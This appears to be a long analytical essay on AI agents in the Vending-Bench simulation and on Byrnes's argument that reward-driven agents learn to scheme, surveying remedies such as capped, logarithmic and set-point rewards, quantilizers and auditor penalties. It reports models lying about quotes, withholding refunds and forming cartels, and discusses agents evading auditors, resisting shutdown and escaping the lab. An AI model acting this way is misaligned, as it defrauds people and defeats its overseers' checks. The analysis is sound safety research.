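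Refusing refunds seems to have earned little. Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 in six Arena games and still finished second, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400. If a game brought 200 justified requests for $2.50 each (an invented but plausible figure for snacks), paying them all would have cost $500, about 7% of its final balance. False quotes may have been worth more, since they lower the price of everything the agent buys afterwards. But an agent can also get a low price by asking several suppliers for quotes and reporting them truthfully.

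Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less, mostly for reasons other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership. It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. Its deliberations were so long that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often, and it did better when the company set it to think less.

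Comparing different models can't show how much lying adds to the bank balance, because the models also differ in skill. Running one model through the same simulated year twice, with lying forbidden in one run, would settle the question, but nobody has done this. On the present evidence, dishonesty is a common but unnecessary way to pursue a bank balance in this simulation.

That is mildly encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the money drive than it might seem. An agent that wants only money will commit fraud if fraud is even slightly more profitable than honesty, and withholding a refund always is when nobody punishes it. GPT-5.5 paid its customers even though this lowered its score, so something other than the goal in its instructions must have influenced it.

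The profits are also simulated, and real customers are harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503. Agents that still struggle to make money honestly provide little evidence of how they would behave once they could do it well, which is when Byrnes expects the trouble to begin.

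### A goal in the instructions and a drive in the reward

The vending agents have a bank balance as their explicit goal, but none of them has the money drive. In the lamp shop, the reward from each sale changed the agent's motivations. In Vending-Bench, a soda sale changes a number in the model's input text. The model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how it behaves, stay the same throughout the year, so the next user can give it an unrelated task.

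The model pursues the balance because its developers trained it to follow instructions. The goal is therefore added to the dispositions the model already had from training. Those dispositions led Fable 5 to refuse insurance fraud and Opus 5.5 to refuse collusion, and an agent with only the money drive would lack them.

The test is milder than the money drive would be because the model has other motives, never receives a reward for a successful lie, and finishes its task after a year with a few thousand dollars at stake. An agent with an open-ended drive would keep pursuing money indefinitely and could be handling sums that make larger crimes worthwhile. In a real deployment with continuing training, Opus 5.5's supplier would have matched the false quote, and the resulting rise in the balance would have made the agent a little more inclined to invent quotes.

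Other differences bias the results in the opposite direction. The instructions encourage ruthlessness, the suppliers include swindlers, and the management ignores complaints. A real owner would be horrified to learn that an agent had formed a cartel in the company's name, and would probably have told it not to.

In an experiment in a real shop, a similar goal in similar words produced a manager that was too soft, which shows how much the rest of the setting matters. Anthropic let a Claude agent called Claudius sell goods in its offices, and Claudius lost money at first because employees talked it into discounts. The company then added a second agent, Seymour, as chief executive, with firm profit targets. Seymour sent Claudius stern messages, one of which ended with an order to "build the empire". Discounts fell by about 80%. But Anthropic reports that when Claudius asked permission to treat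 a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and the number of refunds tripled.

It would be harder to persuade an agent to act against a drive built into its reward function. Seymour's leniency carried no penalty, because its losses never changed its motivations. If each refund had lowered its reward and training had continued, it would have learned to refuse refunds.

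### Is it a fair test of values?

People who have read the results disagree about the phrase "whatever it takes". Some think it makes the results hard to interpret, because a user who gives that order has arguably asked for hard bargaining. An honest person can also bluff in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and betray alliances. On this view, a model that can tell a game from reality has done nothing wrong by lying to a simulated supplier.

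Others answer that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, but nobody told the models that Vending-Bench was one. They also suspect that many people would pay the refunds and quote true prices even if they knew that only their earnings counted. A model with good values should show them especially when it is told to do whatever it takes. A very careful model might first ask whether its employer meant to include fraud.

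The second side seems to have the stronger argument about the instruction. GPT-5.5 had the same goal and paid its refunds, so the wording doesn't force a model to cheat. The claim that most people would stay honest under identical instructions is only a guess, so it would help to know how human players behave.

The worry that the models know they are in a simulation is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the simulation's programmers might have included. Anthropic writes in its principles for Claude that exploiting a flaw in a training environment is generally acceptable, but warns that such environments can be hard to tell from real use. A model that has learned this principle might cheat in Vending-Bench but behave well in a real shop.

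Petersson accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation, but he doesn't think that excuses their behaviour. Inc. Russia reports him as saying that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. His company describes its results as observations rather than a reliable ranking of which models to trust. If knowing about the simulation makes a model behave worse here, it could also make the same model behave better when it recognises a test of its ethics. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models days before the Arena results appeared. Both findings may be accurate for different situations.

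### What language models can show about brain-like AGI

Byrnes thinks the good behaviour of chatbots tells us little about brain-like AGI, because it comes mainly from imitating human text. The same argument applies to bad behaviour. Human writing is full of cartels, bluffing salesmen and ignored complaints, so a model might fix prices because its training text describes people who did. Anyone who accepts Byrnes's argument can't count Opus 5's broken truces as support for his predictions.

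Developers no longer train these models only by imitation. They also use reinforcement on long tasks, and Andon Labs suspects that models learn to misbehave when their training environments reward it. If so, part of the behaviour that Vending-Bench measures came from a process like the one Byrnes describes. The results are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it. Within four months, Claude's conduct improved with Opus 4.8, worsened with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and partly recovered with Opus 5.5. Changes that fast must come from how Anthropic trained each model, but an outsider can't tell whether the cause was a reward, a different choice of texts or a revised set of principles.

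A closer test would train a language model by rewarding it for its bank balance over many simulated years, then give it a different job with no mention of money. If it still schemed to raise the balance, the training would have produced something more like a desire than what an instruction produces. Even that model would start with what it had learned from human writing, including a good deal of ordinary decency, which a brain-like AGI would have to get from somewhere else.

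The most transferable finding is that very different agents kept prices high when doing so was profitable. Calvano's programs used a table of numbers and no language, while the models in the Arena had been trained on a large amount of text about antitrust law. Because such different agents behaved the same way, the explanation probably lies in the market incentive they shared, which a brain-like AGI with the money drive would also face.

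## Caps, satiation, penalties and added drives

An agent that always wants more money has a reason to fix prices whenever doing so is profitable. One possible remedy is to change one line of the reward function so that reward stops increasing once the balance is large enough. Other proposals keep the original drive but limit how hard the agent searches for plans, penalize misconduct, or add other drives.

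### Changing the formula

The changes are easiest to compare in the final-balance version, where the reward depends only on the balance B at the end. The table shows how each change affects the earlier choice between a guaranteed 2 million dollars and a gamble that pays either a trillion dollars or one dollar.

| Drive | Reward for a final balance of B | When the agent takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
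| Linear | B | If the chance of a trillion is above about 0.0002% |
| Capped | B or 1 million, whichever is smaller | Never, since it can't beat the certain payment |
| Time-limited | B on a fixed date, nothing for later money | Same as linear, if the gamble pays out by that date |
| Logarithmic | log B | If the chance of a trillion is above about 52.5% |
| Set point | Minus the distance between B and 1 million | Not at a 1% chance or any higher one |

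With the cap, the certain payment is worth 1 million. A 1% chance of a trillion is worth only 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,001, because the agent gets no reward for anything above the cap. The cap also weakens one motive for resisting shutdown. An agent whose balance has reached the cap loses nothing if its developers switch it off, provided the money stays in the account.

Below the cap, though, the drive is linear. An agent with an empty account would prefer a 50% chance of $1 million to a certain $400,000. A dollar from fraud also counts as much as a dollar from sales.

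An agent whose balance has reached the cap still has a reason to work, because it could lose the money. If the cap is 1,000,000 and there is a 2% chance each year of losing everything, the expected reward a year from now is 980,000. Halving that risk adds 10,000, and halving it again adds 5,000. The agent would keep reducing the risk even as the gains shrink, because money above the cap is of no use to it except as protection. With a billion to spare, it would spend the whole surplus to cut the risk from one in a million to one in two million, although this adds only 0.5 to its expected reward. A programmer could make the agent stop sooner by subtracting a penalty for effort, but the code would then have to measure effort, and the agent could hand the work to systems that the measurement didn't cover.

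### A time limit

An agent rewarded only for its balance on 31 December has no use for money in January. In June, it wouldn't buy a server that takes ten months to pay for itself, and it has no reason to keep running after the deadline. But it would gain by delaying payment of debts and refunds until after the deadline, as with the loan in the 12-month episode.

The time limit applies to the reward, but the agent's desires might extend beyond it. Readers debated this in the comments on Byrnes's post *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). One argued that developers always base rewards on what an agent did over some limited period, so training should favour secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period. Since the period is currently short, he thought Byrnes should conclude only that scheming might happen. Another expected the period to grow to a year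 or even ten, because many valuable tasks are hard to divide into short ones.

Byrnes answered that, in people, no fixed period connects past rewards to future plans. His ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan. He gives a similar example in a 2025 post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, where an eighteen-year-old takes a chemistry class to become a doctor fifteen years later. She has never been a doctor, so no discount factor can explain her choice.

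These examples are less convincing for the money drive, because Byrnes thinks such plans usually depend on an immediate social reward. The student feels proud of doing something that people admire, and an agent with only the money drive wouldn't. It could still acquire long-term desires in the way it came to value mailing lists. If "the shop is growing" often came before a reward, the agent might come to want the shop to grow, with no time limit on that desire. A time limit on the money drive therefore makes long-term scheming less likely but doesn't rule it out.

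Developers could also have a supervisor reward each short step according to how useful it looks for the long run, so that the foresight comes from the supervisor. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is based on this idea. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he expects it to make the agent less capable. He also worries that the agent could develop long-term desires by accident.

### Logarithmic reward

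Under a logarithmic drive, each tenfold increase in the balance brings the same reward. With base-10 logarithms, a trillion dollars is worth 12, 2 million is worth about 6.3, and one dollar is worth 0. If p is the chance of winning, the gamble's expected reward is 12p, so the agent takes it only if p is above 6.3/12, or about 52.5%. The agent is also more careful with the repeated 51% bets, and does best by staking only 2% of its balance each time.

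The exact threshold depends on the worst outcome. If the loser got 1,000 dollars instead of one, the agent would accept any chance of winning above about 37%. If the loser got nothing, it would never accept, because the logarithm falls without limit as the balance approaches zero. Programmers could avoid this by using log(1 + B).

This caution also fades as the agent gets richer and more able to do harm. Suppose it adds any winnings to the money already in its account. Once it holds more than about 17 million, it prefers a 1% chance of a trillion to a certain 2 million. With a billion in the account, it would accept a chance of about 0.03%.

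A logarithmic agent will also pay more than a linear one to protect what it has. With a million dollars in the account and a 2% chance of being left with one dollar, it would pay up to about $241,000 to remove the risk, about twelve times as much as a linear agent. It is less likely to risk everything on a coup, but it has a stronger reason to obstruct anyone who might empty its account. The drive is still open-ended, since doubling the balance from one trillion dollars brings as much reward as doubling it from one million.

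### Caution about uncertain estimates

Another kind of caution corrects for errors in the agent's estimates. When an agent compares many plans, the one that looks best is often one it has overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. One of Byrnes's readers proposed correcting for this by subtracting five standard deviations from each estimate of reward. Suppose the agent expects 2 million from selling lamps, with a standard deviation of 100,000, and 10 billion from an untested scheme, with a standard deviation of 5 billion. After the subtraction, the lamps are worth 1.5 million and the scheme is worth minus 15 billion.

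The reader pointed out that this wouldn't forbid new ideas. The agent could investigate a promising scheme cautiously, perhaps with a small experiment, and proceed if the uncertainty fell far enough. His view that the underlying problem is solved seems too optimistic for the money drive, because the bank's record gives an exact number even when someone has falsified it. An agent certain it could change the record would have no uncertainty to subtract. The method would be more useful if the reward function estimated something harder to measure, such as honest profit, and reliably estimated its own uncertainty.

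### Set points

Hunger fades as an animal eats, and researchers have long explained this with set points, levels that the body acts to maintain. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a theory in which reward is the reduction in distance between the animal's current state and its set point. Under both this theory and ordinary reinforcement learning, a thirsty monkey gets more reward from more water. The two differ only when the monkey has nearly had enough, which is when experimenters usually end the session. The set-point theory can also explain why each extra unit of something tends to be worth less than the one before. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn set points for more abstract things too, including financial stability.

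If the set point is 1 million, raising the balance from 400,000 to 500,000 gives the agent a reward of 100,000, while raising it from 1 million to 1.1 million gives a penalty of the same size. Unlike a capped agent, an agent with a set point doesn't want a surplus, so it has less reason to amass resources in the account.

An agent with a set point for a shop's bank balance has a reason to get rid of unexpected income, for instance by turning away a large customer or buying things the shop doesn't need. It would also object when the owner withdrew or deposited money. A set point replaces the desire for more money with a desire to control the balance, and a capable agent might try to prevent anyone else from using the account. Developers could remove the penalty for surpluses, but that would turn the set point back into a cap.

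Animals have several set points at once, which keeps any single need from dominating. Suppose the lamp agent has one set point for its balance and another for prompt refunds, and is 3 units below the first and 4 below the second. Its straight-line distance from the combined target is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Improving refunds by one unit reduces the distance to about 4.24, while improving the balance by one unit reduces it only to about 4.47. The agent therefore works on refunds first, and as it catches up, the balance becomes relatively more important.

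In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could follow goals of this kind. The models had to keep quantities near a target or balance several objectives over long runs. They often did well at first, but then began increasing one quantity without limit and usually didn't recover. So we shouldn't assume that a model will keep to a target because it understands the instruction. The result is weaker evidence against set points in a reward function, because the goals were in the models' instructions, as in Vending-Bench.

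### Quantilizers

A developer could also leave the drive linear and change how the agent chooses. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts with a large collection of ordinary plans, such as those human shop managers might make. It then picks one at random from the best 1%, rather than picking the plan with the highest score.

This limits the danger. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million involves falsifying bank records, and all such plans score in the top 1%. They would then make up one in ten thousand of the plans the quantilizer might choose. That is 100 times the ordinary rate, but a maximiser would choose such a plan every time if it scored highest.

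The guarantee depends on somebody supplying a collection in which harmful plans are rare. The risk also accumulates. If each independent choice has a 0.01% chance of picking a harmful plan, the chance of picking at least one over ten thousand choices is about 63%. A quantilizer can't do much better than the best ordinary plans, so a company hoping for unprecedented profits might not want one.

### Penalties for detected fraud

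Developers could keep the money drive and subtract a penalty whenever an auditor caught the agent committing fraud. But Byrnes's objection covers all behaviorist rewards, including the auditor's penalty, the bank balance, and the scores a model gives a chatbot's answers.

Suppose a fraud raises the balance by 8 and the penalty for getting caught is 20. The agent's net reward is 8 − 20 = −12 if an auditor catches the fraud and +8 if he misses it. If he catches 80% of frauds and the agent can't tell which ones he will miss, the average is −8, and the agent learns to avoid fraud. But suppose he checks every large payment and ignores small ones. Once the agent notices the difference, its value function can learn −12 for fraud in large payments and +8 for fraud in small ones. Raising the penalty to 2,000 would leave the +8 unchanged, because the auditor never checks small payments.

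Byrnes describes this as a contest between two desires. Rewards consistently favour "follow the rules unless I can get away with it", but they favour "follow the rules" only some of the time, because some violations are rewarded. The first desire should therefore win in the end. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he calls algorithms of this type "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn harmless-sounding aims into dangerous ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" might lead an agent to drug people.

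He expects dishonesty to develop gradually. The agent might first fail to mention something trivial, then keep records that are hard to follow, and later deliberately cover its tracks. He compares this to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to go to outer space, despite having no way to get there. Similarly, an agent that had profited from small undetected violations might want to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could make money by any means and pay it into the account.

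Byrnes claims only that the agent would want to do this if it were sure of getting away with it, and it might never get the chance. He also admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because a learning algorithm in a complicated environment doesn't necessarily find every strategy that would bring more reward.

### Objections to the detection argument

Developers could set traps, usually called honeypots, such as an account that looks easy to rob, and penalise the agent for trying to exploit them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check, and they might deter an agent that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity, but he doubts they would change what it wants. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times will still leave if a riot kills the guards and leaves the gate open. Similarly, after buying a bad scone, Byrnes still likes good ones and learns to choose more carefully.

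The prison example fits the money drive fairly well, because punishing fraud doesn't remove the reward for money, just as punishing an escape doesn't remove the prisoner's reasons for wanting freedom. But Byrnes assumes that the agent has already learned from experience that undetected violations are rewarded. If the auditor and the traps caught every early attempt, the agent would never receive the +8 and might avoid fraud. Byrnes thinks perfect detection is impossible, especially in borderline cases.

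Another objection is that learning might favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn exceptions when these help predict reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost is blue. This is a good reply if the agent has met the exception often enough to learn it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested using a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent, perhaps by having AI assistants monitor it. Byrnes first objected that the assistants would be imperfect and might scheme too. A reader answered that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI had no weaknesses and the helpful ones had many. Developers could also start with an honest human supervisor and use each trustworthy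 assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this was a valid objection to his post and revised it, but he still doubts that the plan would work.

The fraud example suggests that the reader is partly right. If the auditor catches 99% of frauds and the agent can't predict which ones he will miss, fraud is worth about −11.8 on average. So Byrnes's argument requires both that detection is imperfect and that the agent learns which frauds will be missed. The agent is more likely to learn this as it becomes more capable than its overseers, so the objection is strongest where the overseers keep up with the agent.

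Another objection is that developers train today's chatbots partly on human ratings, yet the chatbots don't seem to want to launch coups. Byrnes again answers that these models owe their abilities mostly to imitating text. But he thinks newer training, which rewards models for answers that a program can check, has already led to lying and cheating. In a comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader replied that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training, so Byrnes should be less sure that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The reader added that optimists would expect such models to keep human-like goals even as they became better planners.

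### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks most people avoid ruthlessness because some of their innate rewards depend on what they are thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he attributes much of human social behaviour to a single circuit centred on hypothesised groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its effects depend on whether your brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

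Two of the effects could restrain an agent. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. Approval Reward makes it feel good when friends or people you admire feel positively about you, and bad when they feel negatively about you. The same circuit also makes people enjoy their enemies' suffering and encourages them to provoke those enemies. A developer who copied this part of Category B would presumably want to leave out the reactions to enemies.

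Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why these rewards have to respond to thoughts. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider nearby and out of sight. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would learn to close them. In his account, the brain solves this with a learned predictor inside the reward system that reacts to the thought of a spider.

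The same problem arises with the widow whose savings the agent took. If the agent lost reward only when it saw her cry, it would learn to avoid meeting her. With Sympathy Reward, the thought of her crying would be unpleasant even if the agent never saw her again, so fraud would reduce its reward even if no auditor detected it.

Approval Reward responds most strongly when another person is present and paying attention, but it also responds when people imagine what their friends would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day and explains why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. If someone pressed a button to reward a robot for following rules, he expects the robot would instead learn to want people to notice it following them.

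No one yet knows how to write either reward as code. Byrnes hasn't worked out all the details of Approval Reward in humans, and an AI wouldn't grow up at human speed, in a human body, among people. He also points out that a reward isn't safe merely because it depends on the agent's inner state. A curiosity reward also depends on inner state, and he thinks it makes an AGI harder to align.

A reader asked whether the detection argument also applies here, since an agent could learn to fake whatever internal pattern the reward function looks for. Byrnes partly agreed, and his description of people supports the reader's point. Sympathy Reward motivates people to relieve suffering, but they can also escape the unpleasant feeling by looking away, or may tell themselves that the victim is fine, is unimportant, or deserves it. He finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering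 friend, and thinks part of the answer is that people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate. If so, sympathy alone might not be reliable, and a developer would probably need to add a drive for approval too.

### Sympathy and approval against the money drive

If an agent has both social drives and a money drive, its decisions depend partly on the drives' relative strength. Suppose the thought of robbing a widow reduces the agent's reward as much as losing 50,000 dollars would. With a linear money drive, the agent robs her if she has 60,000 dollars but not if she has 40,000. It might also take ten cents from each of a billion accounts, which would bring in 100 million dollars without a victim it could easily imagine.

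Making the social drives stronger increases the amount of money it would take for the agent to do harm. But a linear money drive has no maximum, so a large enough sum will still outweigh the social rewards unless they can also grow without limit. Very strong sympathy can also be dangerous. Byrnes says sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and that the drive for approval normally holds them back.

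Social drives would be more likely to outweigh a money drive that weakens as the balance grows. With a natural-logarithm drive, stealing 60,000 adds 0.47 to the reward if the account holds 100,000, but only about 0.00006 if it holds a billion. If the thought of the widow reduced the reward by 0.1, the agent would rob her in the first case but not the second. With a capped drive and a full account, even slight sympathy could be enough to prevent the theft, unless the agent wanted her savings to protect its balance. The agent would still need some concern for other people, because neither a cap nor a logarithm provides it.

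The drives could also change each other. The money drive would give the agent a motive to think of its victims as unimportant, which would weaken its sympathy. Byrnes thinks people endorse or reject their own desires largely because of their drive for approval. An agent that admired ruthless traders would therefore become greedier. An agent that admired honest people might see its money drive as a craving and try to get rid of it, and it could probably edit its own code more easily than a person can change a habit.

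We can't tell from human experience whether sympathy would outweigh an innate drive for money, because no person has had an innate reward for every additional dollar. Some people turn down money for the sake of others, and some commit fraud despite feeling guilty. But their desire for money is learned, and it competes with hunger, tiredness, affection and everything else they want.

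## Judging a proposed drive before it is built

A developer who combines drives for money, sympathy and approval in one reward function can't safely build a very capable agent to see which drive dominates, because the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. The developer has to judge the drives in advance, from the code and from what an agent is likely to learn from it.

### Five questions

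Most of the trouble with the money drive would come to light if its designer asked five questions:

1. Can code compute it? A reward function has to run as a program, so a wish in plain English isn't yet a drive.
2. What is the highest-scoring outcome it permits? The designer should imagine an agent that can do anything, including falsifying records and threatening people.
3. Does it ever have enough? If more is always better, the agent always has a use for more resources.
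4. What else might the agent learn to want from it? Credit goes to whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived.
5. Does its best outcome depend on people faring well? If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to protect people only while they are useful.

Byrnes asks the second question about Silver and Sutton's suggested rewards in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and step count could force the user to exercise forever, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for its user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Byrnes challenges Silver and Sutton to write down any reward for human well-being, and says he will show them how an agent could game it.

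Even if the answer is terrible, the agent may not bring that outcome about, because it may lack the ability or have learned to want something less extreme. But the answer shows what the drive would favour if those limits disappeared.

The table applies the questions to four of Byrnes's Category C drives. The answers come from reasoning about each reward, not from experiments.

| | Increase a bank balance | Predict stock prices | Invent a better solar cell | Do what my supervisor wants |
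|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can code compute it? | Yes, from the bank's record | Yes, by comparing forecasts with later prices | Partly: instruments measure efficiency, but "better" also covers cost and lifespan | No, only substitutes such as a button or a rating |
| Highest-scoring outcome | A falsified record showing an enormous balance | Prices that the agent controls, or that never move | A perfect reading, real or faked | As intended, whatever she wants; with a button, a supervisor forced to keep pressing it |
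| Does it ever have enough? | No | Each forecast has a perfect score, but another forecast always follows | Yes, if the reward stops at a target | As intended, when she is satisfied; with a button, no |
| What else might the agent want? | Sales, mailing lists, the reward signal | Calm markets, influence over companies | Laboratories, research funds, flattering readings | Praise, a supervisor who is easy to please |
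| Does the best outcome depend on people faring well? | No | No | No | Only as far as she cares about herself and others |

A drive to predict stock prices could lead an agent to manipulate them, even though forecasting only requires watching the market. Suppose the reward is minus the size of the error in dollars. If the agent forecasts a price of $100 and the share closes at $103, the reward is −3. An agent that can trade could instead sell enough shares to push the price down to $100 and get the maximum reward of 0. Banning it from trading would help, but it could still move prices by spreading rumours. If it controlled the exchange, it could freeze every price so that its forecasts were always correct.

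A solar cell's efficiency is the electrical power it produces divided by the power of the light that falls on it. If a test lamp supplies 1,000 watts and the cell produces 250, its efficiency is 25%. An agent that added a hidden 600-watt lamp would raise the output to 400 watts and the measured efficiency to 40%. Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem* that even an agent that did honest research would have the usual reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. He also thinks it may be possible to build an AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell, without taking over the world, but the efficiency reward alone doesn't guarantee that.

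### Doing what the supervisor wants

The supervisor drive sounds safest because it changes whenever the supervisor changes her mind. The lamp agent loses future income if someone switches it off, but an agent that wanted whatever its supervisor wanted would welcome being switched off if she wanted that. It would also avoid loopholes she would object to, without a separate rule against each one.

Byrnes describes one version, which he associates with Paul Christiano, as an agent that is always trying to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do right now. "Right now" matters because an agent that wanted its supervisor to be satisfied next year could spend the year making her easier to satisfy. Even a perfect version would help a cruel supervisor as readily as a kind one, so other people would depend on the supervisor's goodwill.

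According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to implement a drive to do what a supervisor wants, because the developers have to start from source code, which the computer follows literally. If they already had an agent that adopted their intentions, they could ask it in plain English to keep doing so. To get the first such agent, they need a program that detects whether an agent is doing what its supervisor wants, but her wishes are in her head, where the program can't observe them directly.

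Developers could give a human supervisor a button that sends the AI a reward. This might work well at first, especially if she checked the results before pressing it, so that she didn't reward plans that only sounded good. But the code detects only that the button was pressed. Byrnes warns that this could produce an AGI that tortures people unless they press it. Rewards based on signs of happiness or distress have the same weakness, since an agent could threaten or drug people into showing the right signs.

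Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid the button by inferring what people want from how they behave. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse explains that this requires a model of how behaviour relates to preferences, and that the model will always be partly wrong. For instance, the algorithm might assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. A supervisor who keeps putting off a report she wants to finish would violate that assumption, and the algorithm might conclude that she doesn't care about the report. Skalse considers it crucial to find out whether small errors in the model lead to small or large errors in the inferred reward.

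Byrnes doubts that the method would help much with brain-like AGI. Developers would again have to find unlabelled concepts inside the trained system, this time the concepts of a person and of what she wants. He also isn't confident that making an AGI want whatever one person currently wants would solve the larger problem.

### When one reward can stand in for another

If developers can write only a substitute for what they want, they need to know when an agent can safely optimise the substitute. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a mathematical form. Let J<sub>1</sub>(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J<sub>2</sub>(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains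 policies π and π′ such that

J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. In other words, a pair is hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

The first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the reward function gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no choice that raises its reward makes the owner worse off. If only the attic earns a point, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning just the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

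Small changes in the owner's preferences can also matter. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for every room. This works if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers it to the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. The robot still prefers the attic and bedroom, because they earn it 2 points and the kitchen earns it 1.

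The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. If two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it, meaning they rank all its policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. The set of all stationary policies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state, contains an open set. If an agent can choose any stationary policy, an unhackable substitute for the true reward must therefore either rank all these policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value.

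A simplified lamp shop shows why chance matters so much. Suppose the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Value to the owner | Reward from the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Run an honest business | 10 | 10 |
| Mislead customers | 2 | 8 |
| Close the shop | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the plans in the same order. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin to decide whether to run an honest business or close the shop. On average, this is worth 5 to the owner and earns a reward of 5. Misleading customers is worth only 2 to the owner but earns a reward of 8, so the agent earns more from it even though the owner prefers the coin toss. The same conflict occurs whenever the chance of honest business is between 20% and 80%. It disappears only if misleading customers has the same value in both columns, which makes the two reward functions equivalent.

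This is essentially the proof for agents that can toss a coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues need a longer argument for stationary policies, because an agent following one in effect tosses a new coin at every step. They also show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two policies on the list lead to different behaviour, every reward function has a non-trivial substitute that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. If the lamp agent could choose only from the three plans in the table, with no coin tosses, the balance would be a safe substitute for the owner's wishes. But companies want a highly capable agent partly because it finds plans that nobody has listed.

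The theorem also applies to rewards for narrow tasks, such as a reward only for solar cells. Skalse and colleagues treat the narrow reward as a substitute for one that captures everything else people value. They conclude that the pair will invariably be hackable, so rewarding an agent only for solar cells could put those broader values at risk.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of hackability is strict. A substitute reward counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition also counts the harmless case where a policy scores badly on the substitute and well on the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, and hackability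 doesn't guarantee that any agent will exploit the difference. In practice, developers have usually been able to avoid the problem with some care. The result therefore rules out proving the money drive safe on the grounds that its reward is roughly accurate, but it doesn't show that the drive would lead to disaster.

In a research agenda, Skalse asks how much harm a given error would do, which would be more useful for a developer to know. Answering this first requires a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Comparing their numbers directly doesn't work. Giving 1,000 units of reward for every dollar in the account ranks policies just as the original money drive does, although the numbers are far apart. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 per dollar are nearly identical in size but rank policies in opposite orders.

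Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of these problems could be ready in one to three years if more people worked on it. He adds that it wouldn't cover what an agent learns to want from its reward, which may be the bigger problem. Even a complete theory would leave the fourth question open.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. A developer with an invented drive would presumably do the same. Failure would be strong evidence against the drive, but an agent can pass for reasons that have little to do with safety.

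An agent that behaves well in early tests may lack the dangerous options. A lamp agent that can't break into the bank's computers will never falsify the ledger, whatever its drives. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward and its substitute rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the substitute kept rising. A developer who tested only the early versions would have thought the substitute worked well. Abilities can also appear abruptly. One simulated running robot discovered cartwheeling, which improved its performance so much that it broke the simulator.

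If an agent tries to hide something and fails, the developers get a warning. Byrnes expects them to adjust the reward or the training until the warning goes away, decide they have solved the problem, and go back to building more capable agents, even though the agent may only have become better at hiding things.

If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate in similar situations is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would still fail about a thousand times in a million decisions. Real conditions also include situations unlike the tests, where this limit doesn't apply. If the agent misjudges an unfamiliar plan, further training can normally correct its values afterwards. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory.

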